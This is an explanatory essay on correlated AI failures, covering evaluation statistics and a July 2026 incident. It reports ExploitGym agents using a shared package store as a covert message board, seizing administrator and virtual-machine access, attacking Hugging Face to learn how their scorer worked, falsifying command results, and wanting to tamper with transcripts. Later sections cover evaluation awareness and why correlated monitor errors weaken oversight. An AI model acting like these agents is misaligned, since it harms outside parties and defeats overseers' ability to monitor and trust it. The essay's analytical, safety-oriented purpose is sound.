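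A pooled record averages over such a rise. If a failure rate doubles each training period, from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8 per 10,000 runs, the average over four equal periods is 3.75, less than half the latest rate. A single total can also hide a change in severity. OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant during that training run, while the rate of more serious cases, such as passing on data the other agent was not supposed to have, rose sharply.

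### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products. Each agent was meant to work in isolation, but they all had access to one internal store of software packages, and some discovered that they could leave messages there by creating folders with chosen names.

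OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find information about how the automated scorer for their tasks worked. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

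The share of agents that joined depends heavily on which agents one counts. The first row of the table assumes that OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, because the exact number is not public.

| Agents included | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | 20,000 (assumed) | 3.5% |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | 58% |
| Agents active on the board as the attack grew | 533 | Over 90% |

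An average over all the agents would make the behaviour look fairly uncommon, but nearly every agent on the board while it was happening took part.

Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. If each of the 533 agents had decided independently with a 20% chance of joining, about 107 would have joined, and more than 150 would have been practically impossible. At least 480 joined. Someone who already knew the 20% rate would still have learned a great deal about what the other agents would do next by seeing one succeed, so the agents were not independent given that rate.

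### The same ideas without any messages

Cutting off communication would have made the attack much smaller, but it would not have made the agents independent, because several made the same discoveries separately. Two agents invented personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, and the later one apparently did not know of the earlier attempt. At least three agents falsified the recorded results of their own commands before another agent published a method that spread. According to OpenAI, two agents also separately gained full control of the virtual machines they were running in.

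The agents also had a shared reason to look for unusual methods. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

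A record of solvable tasks would have given little warning of this. If 100,000 agents had worked on such tasks without attacking anyone, the 3/n rule would put the risk for similar tasks below 3 in 100,000. But the record would contain no evidence about what a persistent model does when no permitted method works. Every instance has the same disposition, so all of them would be equally untested in that situation.

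### Seven hundred failures or one

If 700 of 20,000 agents had failed independently, the estimated failure rate would be 3.5%, with a 95% range of about 3.2% to 3.8%. This range is far too narrow because the failures were not independent. Another evaluation of the same size might produce no attackers if the agents found no way to communicate, or thousands if they found one sooner.

Counting the attack as one event better reflects how little we can learn about frequency from the record. One event in one evaluation gives a 95% upper bound of 4.74 such events per evaluation, which barely constrains the rate. But a count of one leaves out the scale of the attack, and dividing one event by 20,000 agents would give a meaningless rate of 0.005%.

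The record should therefore show one event in which about 1,200 agents could have taken part and about 700 did. The number of events should be used to estimate how often a defender will face such an attack, while the number of agents matters for how much harm they can do and what the model is disposed to do. Hundreds of agents could have refused, and Wijk and colleagues describe only one that declined entirely. But these decisions were not independent evidence, because the agents could see what the others were doing. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

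An analyst could also count the events of May to July as separate failures or as one continuing failure. During training in May, agents used the package store as a message board to leave notes for each other, and in late June they gained administrator access to it. Part of the research model's training took place while such a message board existed. On 19 July, instances of a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. Even if these failures were separate, they share a cause. Leftover files can connect instances that never run at the same time, even instances of different models.

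The log was incomplete. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A record drawn up on 18 July would have shown no attack. Wijk and colleagues also found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified results. All the falsifications they found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. To rely on a pooled record, a developer therefore needs a log that the agents cannot change.

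### Records gathered under supervision

A model may behave differently when it judges that it is being tested, which is known as *evaluation awareness*. Every instance makes this judgement with the same weights, so a million instances may all behave well only while they judge that they are being tested. A long record of supervised use can then be nearly useless as evidence about unsupervised use.

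If a model has one failure rate when it classifies a run as a test and another when it classifies the run as real use, only the runs it classifies as real use are evidence about the second rate. The table applies the 3/n rule to a million supervised runs without a failure.

| Share of supervised runs taken for real use | Runs that count | 95% bound on failures in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 3 per million |
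| 10% | 100,000 | 30 per million |
| 1% | 10,000 | 300 per million |
| 0% | 0 | No bound |

If a new version recognises 99% of tests instead of 90%, the same number of runs provides a tenth as much evidence. The tester also has to estimate the share of tests the model recognises. The model's written reasoning gives some indication, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The runs it doesn't recognise as tests must also resemble real use in other respects.

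The ExploitGym agents knew which test they were taking. They had read the published paper about it and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. OpenAI did not use a scorer that read transcripts, but the agents' behaviour still depended on what they thought the scorer would measure.

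These agents misbehaved even though they knew they were in a test, so a test record can also overstate the risk in ordinary use. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for customers who use the same set-up, but the experiment was itself a test, and a model might recognise it as one. The difference also means that a clean record from OpenAI's products would have been poor evidence of how the same model would behave in a research environment.

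Additional supervised runs do not solve this problem. A tester can make tests harder to distinguish from real work, or check a random sample of real work after the agents have finished. If failures are much more common in the sample than in the tests, the tester should not pool the two records.

### Whether several models restore independence

An owner can divide work between models from different companies, or have one model check another. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

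Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards.

| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

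These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how often models fail together. They are more relevant to cross-checking, which misses an error when both models give the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use language models to choose applicants. Each of 20 employers interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If the employers had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly selected model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the models' agreement may not all be error. But a wrongly rejected applicant gains little from applying to more employers if their models reject the same people.

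Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The basic measure is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that would be possible:

(observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

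If the two models agree in this sense on 91% of questions, the result is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by using the probability that each model assigns to each answer, so two different mistakes no longer count as agreement. They applied it to 130 models, divided into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

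They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model that was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

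Such blind spots matter when one model monitors another. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action once in 10,000 tasks and the monitor misses 1% of harmful actions in general. If the agent's failures and the monitor's were independent, a harmful action would get through once in a million tasks. But if the monitor misses half of the harmful actions this agent tends to take, one gets through once in 20,000 tasks.

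### Newer models and panels of judges

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models on choosing the better of two answers. They used the design effect to calculate how many independent judges each panel was equivalent to. The table gives their results for 400 pairs of answers from the RewardBench test.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
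|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| All six of these | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| Five open-weight models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| The six above plus the five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, yet their errors were more strongly correlated than those of the three Gemini models. Each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, two of them would both be wrong on 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. A second model would therefore catch about 40% of the first one's errors, which is useful but far below the 92% it would catch under independence.

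Combining strong models with weaker ones gave more independent evidence, because the errors of a leading model and an open-weight one had an average correlation of only 0.07. But the mixed panel was slightly less accurate on RewardBench than the three strong models alone. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71% against 68%.

The correlation of 0.56 has a wide 95% range, from 0.42 to 0.68, because three accurate judges make few errors on 400 pairs. Mistakes in the answer key could inflate it. If the key were wrong for 2% of the pairs, three judges that chose correctly on those pairs would all be marked wrong together, which would account for a quarter of an 8% error rate. Hossain and colleagues changed some labels at random and found little effect on the ten open-weight judges, but the effect could be larger for judges with so few real errors.

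Other panels had similar problems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined whether judges from seven model families would outvote each other's mistakes when judging whether one sentence follows from another. It estimates that the whole panel was worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and on one test the panel beat its best member by only 0.2 percentage points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which model that was.

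Averaging across models also did little to improve the numerical estimates. With 15 independent models, the average error should shrink by a factor of √15, or about 3.9. In three of the four comparisons in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, it shrank by a factor of only 1.00 to 1.04.

All these results concern questions with known answers, so nobody can infer from them how often two models would attack the same company. In the July incident, agents running on both models used the same message board and joined the same attack, which shows that using two models does not guarantee separate behaviour. An owner who relies on different models should also keep them from communicating.

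### Failures that do stay separate

Many failures affect one instance at a time. If an agent makes a mistake because of an unlucky sequence of words, another instance will probably choose differently, and a second attempt may succeed. When agents work on unrelated tasks, even faults that depend on the input will appear at different times. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched in July never used the message board.

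A developer can measure how much chance contributes by running failed tasks again from the same starting point. Suppose 1% of all attempts fail, but 30% of the failed tasks fail again when repeated. The correlation between attempts at one task is then

(0.30 - 0.01) / (1 - 0.01) = 0.29

Ten attempts at each task would have a design effect of 3.6, so they would count as fewer than three independent attempts. If only 1% of the failed tasks failed again, the correlation would be zero and all ten would count as independent. This check covers only the effect of the task, so it cannot detect dependence from messages between agents or from a later update.

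When instances fail separately, a developer can also see a fault in a few of them and correct it in all. With AI models, however, a developer can easily block one route to a failure without changing the disposition behind it. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the weakness that had given agents administrator access and moved to a fresh package store, which erased the old messages. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, agents had found new ways to leave messages in the store.

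### Grounding every instance

When every aircraft of one type may share a fault, a regulator can ground them all, including those that have flown without trouble. A developer can do the same with all copies of a model. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack and had locked away the weights. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the model itself and of models derived from it.

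Shutting down the model means treating the 700 failures as having one cause present in every instance. This is the cautious choice when nobody can yet say which tasks are safe, but it depends on knowing where all the copies are. On 29 July, OpenAI found another saved version from the same family still in use and shut that down too.

This model was relatively easy to take out of service because only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a much smaller part in the attack, was still publicly available when the investigators published their report in August. Withdrawing a public model would itself be a common-cause failure for its customers, because it would stop every agent running on it at once, including those doing important work safely. Customers who need to keep working therefore need a tested alternative, preferably from a different model family, though it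 will share some of the same errors.

OpenAI decided to return models to use one kind of work at a time, with restrictions and monitoring. This limits the scope of the next failure, but a restart without incidents in a few restricted settings would provide little evidence about how the models would behave in the settings that remain closed.

### Insuring losses that happen together

Insurance works best when customers have losses at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that use the same model, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of it. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, or $10,000 per customer.

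| How the losses happen | Typical year | Very bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | About $100 million | About $130 million |
| All from one shared trigger | Nothing | $10 billion |

In the second case, the bad year comes once in a century on average, but the insurer must keep $10 billion available every year to pay for it. If holding that much capital costs 5% a year, it adds $500 million a year, or $50,000 per customer. The premium would have to be about $60,000 instead of little more than $10,000, although the average loss is the same.

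An insurer that cannot charge this much can exclude losses from AI, or limit the total it will pay to all customers after one event. It can also limit how many of its customers depend on the same model. Covering customers of several AI companies helps less than it appears to if their models fail on the same inputs.

Past claims are a poor guide to the right premium. If a shared trigger occurs once a century on average, an insurer has a 95% chance of seeing no claims from it in five years, however many customers it has. The contract also has to specify whether failures with a shared trigger count as one event. If 700 customers each lose $1 million and the insurer caps its payments at $50 million per event, it owes $50 million if the losses count as one event and $700 million if each counts separately.
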